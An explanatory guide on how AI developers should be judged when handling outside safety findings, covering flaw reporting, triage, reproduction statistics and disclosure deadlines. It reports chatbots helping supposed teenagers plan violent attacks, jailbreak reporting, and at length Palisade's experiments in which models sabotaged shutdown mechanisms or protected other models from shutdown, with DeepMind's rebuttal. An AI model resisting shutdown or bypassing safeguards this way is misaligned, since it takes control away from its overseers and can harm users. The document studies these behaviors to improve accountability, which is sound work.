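# How to judge whether AI developers respond adequately to external safety findings

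## External safety findings and what a response involves

AI developers test their models for dangerous behavior before releasing them. Outsiders test them too, mostly after release, and some report that a model deceives its users, helps with violence or acts beyond its instructions. The developer can then fix the problem, dispute the report or say nothing.

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, published a test of ten popular chatbots, run with the broadcaster CNN. Testers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and asked for help planning violent attacks. Eight of the ten chatbots helped, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reported that Meta AI assisted the attacker in 97% of its responses and Perplexity in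 100%. Meta replied that it had taken steps to address the issues, while Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models with improved safety features, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

Nobody can tell from such statements alone whether the replies were adequate. A reader of Meta's reply would want to know what the company changed, whether it then retested the chatbot with the researchers' requests, and how often the chatbot still helped. Google and OpenAI may have given a complete answer if someone had tried the same requests on the newer models and been refused, but without such a test they gave no answer.

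### Findings, flaws and incidents

An external finding is a documented claim of model misbehavior by someone who does not work for the developer. The claim can be wrong. For example, the tester may have counted a harmless answer as dangerous, or made too few attempts to support the published rate. A developer that demonstrates such an error has responded well, even if it doesn't change the model.

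*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source system for reporting AI flaws, defines four terms for what a finding may describe. A *flaw* is a set of conditions or behaviors that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. An *incident* is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. *Hazard* and *vulnerability* both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident; safety engineers tend to use the first term and security professionals the second. *Flaw* is the broadest term, since it requires neither a malicious person nor any harm so far.

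In the CCDH test, the flaw was that the chatbots helped a supposed 13-year-old plan an attack. If a real teenager had used the advice to hurt someone, that would have been an incident. The two categories can overlap, because a policy violation is enough to count as an incident and a chatbot may violate its developer's policy by helping a tester. It is still useful to keep "incident" for events outside a test, because an incident may have victims whom the company should notify or help, while a flaw found in a test gives the company a chance to act before anyone gets hurt.

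### Who reports, and from what position

Findings come from people with very different views into a model and different reasons for looking.

| Finder | Usual access | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | Public product or paid programming interface, sometimes with free credits from the developer | Journals and conferences reward new, general results; a ban from the service would end the work |
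| Advocacy groups | Ordinary accounts | Striking results help the campaign; usually no commercial tie to the developer |
| Journalists | Ordinary accounts, plus documents and users' records from sources | News value and deadlines; little reason to rerun a test months later |
| Government auditors | Ordinary accounts, or more where the law or an agreement provides it | They answer to a legislature or ministry, and their remit limits what they test |
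| Invited evaluators | Early or privileged access | Future invitations, and sometimes fees, depend on the developer |
| Users | Their own conversations | They want their own problem solved and seldom record the settings |

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators have the same access as the public, which means they can only send requests and read the outputs. A small but growing number of government institutes have had more access, in some cases to internal documents and to the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A tester with an ordinary account can therefore show that a behavior occurs but usually can't explain why. The developer has the logs and the model itself, so the lack of an explanation is a poor reason to dismiss a report.

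Outside evaluators with better access tend to be less independent. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that these evaluators usually rely on the company for either access or pay, and that the company controls the terms in both cases. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators with employee-like privileges, and disputes soon followed over what those evaluators may publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives respectable reasons for inviting assessors, such as confirming the company's own results and bringing in expertise it lacks. But assessors can still face unspoken pressure. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, draw on earlier work showing that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure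 feel pushed to avoid findings that could endanger their future access.

Uninvited testers don't face that pressure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists freedom from commercial and contractual ties among the main strengths of third-party evaluation, along with a diversity that developers' own teams lack. Freedom to publish is only part of independence. Adan and colleagues also require that evaluators be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep doing so over time. An advocacy group that can afford only one round of testing can publish what it likes but may be unable to check whether the developer's fix worked.

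None of these incentives shows that a particular finding is false. A campaigning group may choose requests on which chatbots are likely to fail, which is a reason to read its methods before quoting its percentages. Different finders also notice different kinds of problems. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, compared AI vendors' disclosure policies with 320 publicly recorded incidents and with the academic literature. Vendors and academics mostly dealt with technical vulnerabilities, while most of the public incidents concerned harmful content. A developer that listened only to security researchers would miss many of the problems its users encounter.

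### Why software practice fits only in part

Software companies have dealt with outside reports of security flaws for decades. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the company first and both work towards publication by an agreed date. CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken in reports and brokered fixes between companies since 1988 (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). AI developers can copy much of this, but models differ from ordinary programs in ways that make reports harder to confirm and fixes harder to judge.

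A language model can refuse a request and comply with the identical request a minute later, whereas a software bug usually appears whenever someone repeats the right steps. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 5% of attempts. A developer who tries ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of seeing none, and could sincerely report that the flaw does not exist. Yet at that rate, a million attempts would produce about 50,000 dangerous answers. For this reason Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, ask finders to state how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts, rather than submit a single screenshot.

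Fixing a model is also less exact than fixing ordinary software. An engineer can often trace a bug to a line of code and rewrite it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that a model's flaws are harder to pin down because its behavior comes from data instead of a programmer's logic. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but either measure may stop the reported wording and still let a paraphrase through.

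People in the field disagree about how hard such repairs are. Google has argued that disclosure programs are the wrong tool for jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards), because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right about the difficulty, a developer should still have a way to receive reports and should tell the finder how long a slow repair will take.

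One flaw can also affect several companies' products. Jailbreaks often transfer between models, and many apps run on a model that another company developed. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) found that each app inherits the baseline safety of its underlying model. Adversarial requests succeeded in about 2% of attempts against Anthropic's model and 62% against Google's Gemini. App makers can add their own protections, which the audit found sometimes make a real difference, but they normally cannot retrain the underlying model. A finder who reports a flaw to only one company may leave the others exposed, since Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors.

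Most commercial models run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can change them without users noticing. After a fix, an outsider may no longer be able to reproduce the original problem, and by the time a finding is published, the developer may have retired the model tested. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a finding to apply only to the version tested, with a new assessment after each update. That rule protects developers from outdated accusations, but it also means that a new release is not in itself evidence of a fix. In the Media Ecosystem Observatory's audit, a newer Gemini release showed no improvement on the adversarial measure. The audit was separate from the CCDH test and does not refute Google's reply to that test, but it shows why Google needs to support that reply with a test result.

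Some security specialists doubt that AI flaws need special treatment. In their view, as Piao and colleagues describe it, the test is whether someone has breached a security property, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. This test works well for leaks but less well when the text itself is harmful, as with advice on attacking a school, because no one has broken into anything. Companies' policies reflect the same distinction. Piao and colleagues found that 91% put violations of security goals in scope, but only 45% included harmful output and 17% included hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact.

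### The 2025 proposal for reporting flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with 34 authors from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy, sets out the most developed plan for adapting software practice, in four parts. Longpre describes the background in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025): people who find flaws either email the developer and hear nothing more, or shame the company on social media, and neither route ensures a repair.

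The first is a standard flaw report. People who find flaws often do not know what to report, when or to whom, and developers receive reports they cannot act on. The form has fields for the system, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. It also has tags for *triage*, the sorting of reports by credibility, severity and urgency.

The terms of service of leading AI companies prohibit outside safety research, as Stanford HAI has pointed out, so a researcher who probes a chatbot in good faith risks a ban or a lawsuit. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter against this in March 2024. Under the proposed *safe harbor*, a developer would promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they had broken published rules of engagement. HackerOne (2026), which runs reporting programs for others,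 has since issued a standard text for such promises. Adoption is voluntary, as CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* notes, so the text protects researchers only where a developer adopts it.

Third, each developer would run a disclosure program with a proper interface, published rules and a scope that covers safety as well as security. Many companies offered only an email address, which doesn't let the finder track whether a report has been reproduced and fixed. Piao and colleagues found no disclosure channel at 36% of the 264 vendors they examined. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for jailbreak reports, but that their programs for chemical, biological and nuclear risks required participants to keep even fixed problems secret. Anthropic's newer program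 for cyber jailbreaks has no such condition.

The last part, a Disclosure Coordination Center, would address shared flaws by routing each report to everyone who could act on it, from model developers and hosting services to app makers and government agencies. It would also set the period before publication and keep a public record of what developers did. No such center exists yet. FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, does some of this routing by sending one report to many recipients, but it cannot keep that record because it doesn't store reports centrally.

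Most of this plan is about how a report reaches the people who can fix the flaw. A developer could adopt every part it is responsible for and still fix the model badly.

### What to judge in a response

A response consists of reproduction, disclosure, mitigation and tracking. Reproduction means that the developer obtained the reported behavior again under stated conditions, or ran enough trials to show that it does not occur at the reported rate. Disclosure covers whom the developer told, how much and how soon, with deadlines that depend on how dangerous the behavior is. A mitigation is any change meant to make the behavior rarer or less harmful, such as restricting the product or retraining the model, and it has to work on more than the examples in the report. Tracking means testing for the same problem in later releases.

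Independent verification can be applied to all four of these. It is a check by a party that the developer does not control and that has enough access to discover whether the developer's claims are false. That party can repeat the developer's trials, compare its public account with the original report, attack the repaired model with new wording, and run the old requests on the next release. How far to believe a developer on any of the four depends on whether it has only made a claim, published its methods and results, or let an outsider confirm them.

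The speed and courtesy of a developer's reply are poor guides to whether its response is adequate. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful requests to the address that xAI, now SpaceXAI, provides for reporting model problems. He received only an automated reply. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave leads, tests models for several developers before release and has contacts inside others. In its experience, the companies listen, but they dispute the severity of findings, decide alone when to make repairs, and do not guarantee that they will act.

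A good process can also end without a safer model. A developer might reproduce a flaw carefully, publish the result and then find that every filter that stops the behavior also blocks legitimate requests. The developer deserves credit for its honesty, but its users are still exposed to the flaw.

Conversely, a model can improve without the finder hearing about it. Retraining for another purpose may accidentally remove the behavior. A company may also stay quiet about a deliberate fix for legal reasons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of known risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. A developer's silence is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed, and retesting the model can reveal an unannounced fix.

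## Receiving, triaging and reproducing a finding

A developer has to decide whether to investigate a report before anyone knows whether the report is right. If it demands too much proof, it will turn away people who have found real flaws, but if it demands too little, its staff will spend their time on isolated bad answers.

### What makes a finding credible

In August 2024, participants at the DEF CON hacker conference looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model developed by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people submitted 200 flaw reports in two days. A panel judged whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the hacker had shown a single example of a known kind of failure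 rather than a systematic flaw.

A report should state how often the problem occurred, as Longpre and Appel ask, which requires counting all trials, including those in which nothing went wrong. At DEF CON, the software logged every request and answer, so participants couldn't hide their failed attempts. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data.

The report should also name the exact model version and say how the tester accessed it. A chatbot app may add hidden instructions and filters that the paid programming interface lacks, so the same model can behave differently in each. The report should include full transcripts, because an earlier message may have led the model to its answer.

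What the finding means also depends on who decided that an answer was harmful, and by what rule. It depends too on the comparison condition, in which the tester changes one thing and repeats the test. For example, if a chatbot in the CCDH test would help a supposed adult as often as a supposed 13-year-old, its developer has a problem with violence in general, which better age checks would not solve.

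An outsider with an ordinary account can supply most of this, although companies do not always show users the exact version. If something is missing, the developer should ask for it before rejecting the report. At DEF CON, one security engineer first submitted single jailbreaks, which the panel rejected. After several discussions with the panel, he produced systematic demonstrations and earned $2,350, including a bonus for the best body of work.

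### How severity changes the threshold

A developer can act on a report without fully believing it. Suppose a temporary restriction would cost a company $1 million and would prevent $100 million in harm if the reported flaw is real. The restriction is worth its cost if the chance that the flaw is real exceeds 1%. In general, acting is worthwhile when that chance exceeds the cost of acting divided by the harm avoided, so developers should act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is more severe.

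This reasoning applies to investigations and reversible measures. It does not make the report more likely to be true, and a company that restricts a feature as a precaution can still conclude later that the finder was wrong.

The DEF CON panel added a $50 reward for an interesting single example and kept its $500 reward for a systematic failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so by the end of the first day the panel required jailbreak reports to show a systematic failure. A single transcript can be enough to open a case, but a developer needs to limit how many such cases it opens, and severity is a sensible basis for that limit.

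Company programs do not always follow this logic. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Bug Bounty program, it required that attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent be reproducible at least 50% of the time. For other harmful actions by its agents, it set no percentage but asked for "plausible and material harm". SecurityWeek reported that the top reward of $7,500 goes to consistently reproducible, high-severity issues.

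A 50% success-rate threshold is defensible for deciding whom to pay but too high for deciding what to investigate. An attacker who tries an attack that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A developer with such a threshold needs another process for handling severe flaws that appear less often.

Severity also depends on how many people are affected. Researchers consulted by the FLARE-AI team pointed out that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may look minor in one conversation but be serious across millions. The FLARE-AI form therefore has separate questions about harm to individuals and harm to society.

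### What reporting channels ask for

Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. Nine of the experts worked for AI developers and 14 were academics. Some of the security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found.

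Only three of the 12 systems let the finder remain anonymous: Anthropic's form on the HackerOne platform, CERT/CC's form and the AI Incident Database. Anonymity protects people who fear retaliation, but it makes it hard for the developer to ask them questions. Nine systems had a route to public disclosure, and eight had a process for coordinating with other organizations. OpenAI's form for reporting content had neither, although the company's separate security program on the Bugcrowd platform offered both disclosure and coordination. The other two systems without a route to disclosure were those of the US cybersecurity agency CISA and MITRE ATLAS, a register of attacks on AI systems.

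MITRE ATLAS's form had 53 fields and OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had seven, but longer forms did not necessarily cover what developers needed most. To fix a flaw, a developer needs to know the model, its version, the access route and the finder's location, since laws differ by country. Most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, which recipients wanted to know because it affects how quickly they must act.

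The experts disagreed about how much a form should ask, with finders wanting it short and recipients wanting detail. FLARE-AI's compromise is a form with up to 30 fields, six of them required, that shows each finder only the questions that fit the case. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether this produces more reports or faster triage. Most of the people they consulted came from North America and Europe.

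The developer's intake form should have few required fields, accept "unknown" as an answer and ask for a session identifier, so the developer can look up the model version and settings in its own logs. It should also ask what the finder expected the model to do and what it did. The developer should preserve the relevant logs and model version on the day a serious report arrives, because a routine update could otherwise remove what is needed to check the claim.

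Whoever judges the report needs relevant knowledge. The DEF CON panel consulted legal experts and had to work out whether particular chemical formulas described dangerous substances. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends that organizations track every issue they identify and rank it by risk. The finder should be able to see that record for their own report, including the reason for any rejection, and be able to submit better evidence.

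Reports that a model generates child sexual abuse material need a separate route from the start, because possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime. Few of the surveyed systems warned finders about this. FLARE-AI has finders state at the outset whether a report involves such material and directs such reports to the appropriate authorities.

### Reproducing the behavior

Reproduction starts with restoring the reported version and its settings, including hidden instructions, filters, connected tools and the setting that controls how random the answers are. At DEF CON, the organizers paired OLMo with WildGuard, a separate model that detects harmful requests. While processing reports, the panel discovered that this setup was more permissive than expected, because when WildGuard flagged a request, the system asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, and OLMo could still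 comply. A guaranteed refusal would have been safer. If the panel had tested only the setup it expected, it might have told the hackers that some of their jailbreaks did not work.

A company can usually still run the reported version internally after retiring it from public use. Testing only the newest model shows whether that model has the problem, but it cannot show that the finder was wrong about the earlier one.

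Next, the developer sends the original requests, unchanged and in the same order, in a fresh session each time. It should score the answers by the finder's rule before applying its own. Suppose the finder counts any partial help with an attack as a failure and the developer counts only complete plans. They could report very different failure rates from identical answers, and the developer might announce that it could not reproduce the finding.

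After running the original case, the developer varies it, for instance by changing the wording, the language or the user's stated age. This can reveal that the flaw is wider than the report suggested. It can also identify the condition that produces the behavior, but for that the developer should change one thing at a time.

The result should be a rate with a margin of uncertainty. If the behavior appears in 12 of 50 runs, the observed rate is 24%, but a standard 95% interval extends from about 14% to 37%. A developer that sees it in 8 of 50 runs, or 16%, has not refuted the finder's 24%, because two samples of that size can easily differ by that much through chance. The same caution applies to comparisons of rates between model versions.

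Finally, the developer should publish the version and settings it tested, the number of trials and failures, and the scoring rule. It should also say how many runs it left out and why. If the requests are dangerous, it can withhold them and still publish the counts and the method.

### What a run of clean trials shows

Developers often report that they tried a request and saw no problem. How much that proves depends on how many times they tried it and how often the finder reported seeing the problem.

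If the true rate is 24%, each run has a 76% chance of being clean. The chance that 20 independent runs are all clean is 0.76 to the twentieth power, or about 0.4%. A developer that gets 20 clean runs under the reported conditions therefore has strong evidence against a rate of 24%.

If the true rate is 2%, the same calculation gives 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about 67%, so twenty clean runs are the most likely outcome even though the flaw is real. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, the developer needs 149 runs, the smallest number *n* for which 0.98 to the power *n* is no more than 0.05.

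| True rate | Chance that 20 runs are all clean | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior once |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.4% | 11 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The *rule of three* reverses the calculation. If a tester sees no cases in *n* independent runs, the upper limit of the true rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. This limit is the rate *p* at which the tester would have a 5% chance of seeing no cases, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *np* is about 3.

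Twenty clean runs are therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 15% (the exact figure is 14%, since the approximation is rough for small samples). A thousand clean runs lower the limit to 0.3%. The limit never reaches zero, and even 0.3% may be a lot for a widely used product.

These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the conditions match those in the report. If the developer has set the randomness to its minimum, a thousand repetitions may produce nearly the same answer each time and amount to little more than a single test. A thousand runs of one request also give little evidence about how the model would respond to a paraphrase. To make a claim about a whole kind of request, the developer has to sample many different requests of that kind.

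### Four ways to dispute a finding

The reply **"It does not occur"** contradicts the finder's observation, so it needs the closest match to the original conditions. The developer should show that it tested the reported version through the reported access route, with enough runs to rule out the reported rate. It should also show that its test could have detected the behavior, for example by including a case where the model is known to fail. If the finder's transcripts are authentic, the developer can at most show that the behavior is rarer than claimed. To say that the behavior never happened, it would have to find an error in the transcripts or the scoring.

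Sometimes the developer and the outside researchers agree that the transcripts show the reported behavior but disagree about its cause. More runs of the same test won't settle this. The developer needs to run an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results, and should state those predictions in advance if possible. It should also say what risk remains if its own explanation is right, because an action can be harmful even when its cause is innocent.

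**"It occurs only in artificial conditions."** Data on how often the conditions arise in real use would support this claim, as would a test showing that the behavior disappears without them. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team offered both kinds of evidence in response to tests in which models schemed or committed sabotage to preserve themselves. The behavior fell to almost nothing when the instructions did not stress the model's goal, and the team said that businesses' instructions almost never include that emphasis.

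That reply applies only to findings that depend on the condition in question. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz later tested whether models would protect other models from shutdown. One of the researchers told Fortune that their instructions did not stress the importance of tasks or goals at all. Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other model. Google would need a different argument to dismiss that result as artificial. Attackers also complicate this kind of reply, because they can create unusual conditions on purpose.

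A developer that says a reported behavior is intended or out of scope should be able to point to a published policy that predates the report and clearly covers the behavior. At DEF CON, a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The documentation given to participants could be read as supporting that use, while another document they had not received ruled it out. The panel accepted the report and changed the documentation. This fixed the contradiction, but OLMo could still give the same bad advice to anyone who had not read the new text.

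A developer's responsibility can extend beyond the scope of its reward program. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information anyone can find with a search engine, which is reasonable given a limited budget. It also excludes jailbreaks in general from its public program and runs occasional private campaigns for certain harms, such as biological risks. The developer may not owe money for a report that falls outside the program, but it still has to decide whether the behavior is dangerous.

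### The dispute over Palisade's shutdown experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, reported that some models interfered with attempts to turn them off. Google DeepMind researchers responded with their own experiments. They accepted that the behavior occurred but disputed what it meant.

Palisade's post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) describes the test, in which each model received a series of simple math problems. Partway through, it received a notice that its computer would shut down, which would prevent it from finishing. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without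 the instruction.

Commenters objected that Palisade had given the models contradictory orders, since a model that allowed the shutdown could not complete its task. Palisade then wrote four clearer instructions, the strongest of which said that shutdown should take priority over any other instruction. Resistance fell, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests under an instruction to allow it even if the task was unfinished.

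Palisade also looked for signs of a survival motive. Every model tested resisted shutdown more often when told that it would never run again afterward. Palisade did not treat this as proof, because the scenario was unrealistic and the models had probably recognized it as fiction. In the comments on the post, a team member wrote that a survival drive was only one hypothesis and mostly not a good explanation.

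Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, replied in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025). The researchers rebuilt the test from Palisade's published transcripts and ran it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 trials in each condition. They scored it more strictly than Palisade, which had counted only successful sabotage. They counted any action other than proceeding immediately to the shutdown, even a brief look around the system.

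| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown requested only after the task | 100% |

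The 84% does not necessarily contradict Palisade's finding that Gemini always complied when told to, because the two teams counted different things. Comparing the percentages requires checking how each team scored its results.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, with 500 samples each, under both versions of the clearer instructions and when the shutdown came after the task. By the rule of three, the true rate of non-compliance under those exact conditions is below about 0.3% for Gemini and 0.6% for each OpenAI model. The DeepMind researchers did not claim their wording would work elsewhere and expected that resistance could return in a modified test.

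This is the right kind of experiment for a rebuttal that disputes what a finding means. If the models had a strong drive to survive, the threat of replacement should have produced at least some resistance, and removing the conflict with the task should have made little difference. Neither happened. Gemini's written reasoning also supported the rebuttal. When it failed to comply after an advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or save its progress, and in 89% of those cases it also wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. Another copy of Gemini classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample.

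However, the successful instruction changed two things at once. It said that shutdown took priority, and it told the model how to comply. The researchers added the second part because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from each change.

The DeepMind researchers also tried Palisade's clarified instructions in their version of the test and found them less effective than their own. They thought this showed how sensitive the models are to wording. The result also supports Palisade's finding, because a second team, working for a company whose model was among those tested, confirmed that models can still resist when given an instruction most people would consider clear.

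Palisade later extended the work to 13 models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they were not instructed to allow it. With an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

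Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different account of Grok 4, reporting that its resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, and Live Science does not say where the instruction was placed. Palisade had earlier found that models resisted more often when the instruction was moved from the user's message to the developer's. A difference in placement might therefore explain the gap, but neither account confirms this.

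Even the lower figures are hard to explain by ambiguity alone. An instruction to allow shutdown with the task unfinished resolves the conflict, yet Grok 4 resisted in two thirds of runs. According to Live Science, Palisade's preferred explanation is that training on tasks led some models to put completing the task ahead of following instructions, though Palisade said this needed further work. This explanation is closer to DeepMind's than the public argument suggested, since neither relies on a wish to survive. They differ over whether the fault is mainly in the instructions or in the model's training.

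Thorstad's broader objections are that Palisade used a single task in which no serious harm was possible, and that most of the disobedience under clear instructions came from one model. These are good reasons not to infer that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, which is the claim Thorstad is examining. They don't affect the narrower finding that particular models disobeyed particular instructions at the reported rates.

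Some readers of the DeepMind post questioned its conclusion. One argued that a model which protects its task until explicitly told not to is already following the reasoning that safety researchers fear, namely that staying on is useful for almost any goal. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that he was much less worried if a plain instruction could override that reasoning. Another reader cited Anthropic's experiments, in which models tried to avoid replacement even without a conflicting goal. The DeepMind tests covered a different setting, so they cannot be used to settle that point.

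Palisade showed that several models often resisted shutdown, and that they sometimes did so even under clear instructions. It published its code and transcripts, which let others check the work. The DeepMind researchers showed that this test provides little evidence of a survival drive, and described their conditions and scoring in enough detail for readers to see where the results differed. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week outside replication that used Palisade's looser scoring, left open whether resistance would return under greater pressure once the instructions were clear.

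A developer could therefore cite the DeepMind work to reject headlines claiming that models want to live, but not to dismiss the finding altogether. The DeepMind researchers called the behavior a legitimate concern, because users cannot foresee every conflict when they write instructions and an AI agent might cause harm that nobody intended. Even if a model overrides a shutdown order only to finish its task, the developer still has to make it obey.

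## Disclosing the finding and the response

When a developer finishes investigating a report, only its staff know the result. The finder, the people the flaw affects, other developers, the authorities and the public all have some claim to know it. They need different amounts of detail at different times, and a few readers of a public notice may want to misuse what they learn.

### Five audiences

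The developer should tell the finder within a few days that somebody has read the report. It should then share the result of its attempt to reproduce the behavior, its reasons if it disagrees, and a date for the next step. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC promises to tell reporters about significant changes in a case, as far as it can without revealing what others told it in confidence. A developer can reasonably withhold what it was told in confidence too, along with details that would help someone get around its filters. But it should always give the finder its conclusion, because a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether to keep waiting or to publish.

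The developer should tell affected users about a flaw as soon as they can act on the information, which may be long before a fix exists. A parent can stop a child from using a chatbot, and a business can remove an AI agent's permission to delete files, without knowing which request causes the failure. If the flaw has already hurt someone, the developer should contact that person directly and immediately, even if they have never used the product, as when a model reveals a stranger's private details.

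Companies that build apps on the model are also users, and their customers depend on what they know. Willis (2025), announcing a policy change at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used products, describes an "upstream patch gap" in ordinary software. The gap occurs when a supplier has a fix ready but the companies that ship the finished product haven't yet included it. An app that still runs an older version of a model has the same problem, so its maker needs to know which version to move to.

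Other developers whose models may share the flaw need the most detail, including the actual requests, because they have to test their own models. They should get it before the public does. CERT/CC gives early information to anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products turn out not to be vulnerable. AI developers don't routinely share findings this way, so the finder has to contact every company separately, and Longpre and colleagues note that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. Until there is something like the coordination center Longpre and colleagues proposed, the developer that has confirmed a flaw is well placed to warn the others. It can leave out its customers' data, the design of its safeguards and, if the finder prefers, the finder's name.

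Authorities should receive what the law requires by the legal deadline, and sooner if lives are at risk. They can also receive details too dangerous to make public, if they can keep them confidential.

The public should get an account of the flaw and the response by an agreed date, even if the repair isn't ready. If the finding is already public, a developer that disputes it should also publish its evidence. Finders should in turn publish the developer's response alongside their findings. CERT/CC posts vendors' statements with its own notices and does not omit them for disagreeing with its assessment.

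### Deadlines in software security

The international standards do not set deadlines in days. ISO/IEC's *Vulnerability disclosure* (ISO/IEC 29147, 2018) covers how vendors receive reports and publish remedies. It makes a disclosure timeline an optional part of a vendor's policy because no single fixed process could suit every case. Its companion, *Vulnerability handling processes* (ISO/IEC 30111, 2019), covers internal handling and recommends that vendors set a target schedule for developing remedies and guard against premature disclosure. A developer could therefore follow both standards and still give itself a very generous schedule.

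CERT/CC is stricter. It publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendor has a patch. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later if the fix requires hard changes, for example to the core of an operating system. CERT/CC tells vendors that it generally counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact them, so they cannot gain time by not responding. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) is the center's handbook for everyone involved in the disclosure process.

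Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy gives the vendor 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 days to install it. If the patch comes out on day 47, Project Zero publishes the details on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, it publishes then, although a vendor that will finish within another 14 days can ask for a grace period. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the vendor has 7 days.

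Project Zero rarely extends its disclosure deadlines. Google Project Zero (2019) lists extensions in 10 of 2,103 cases, or about 0.5%. One extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors.

### Deadlines when the remedy is retraining

Retraining a model can easily take longer than 90 days. The developer has to collect examples, train the model, check that the change has not damaged anything else and perhaps wait for the next planned release. CERT/CC's allowance for hard changes and the Spectre case are precedents for giving the developer more time. But Project Zero grants an extension in only about one in 200 cases. If AI developers could claim an extension whenever the remedy involved training, most safety findings would have no deadline.

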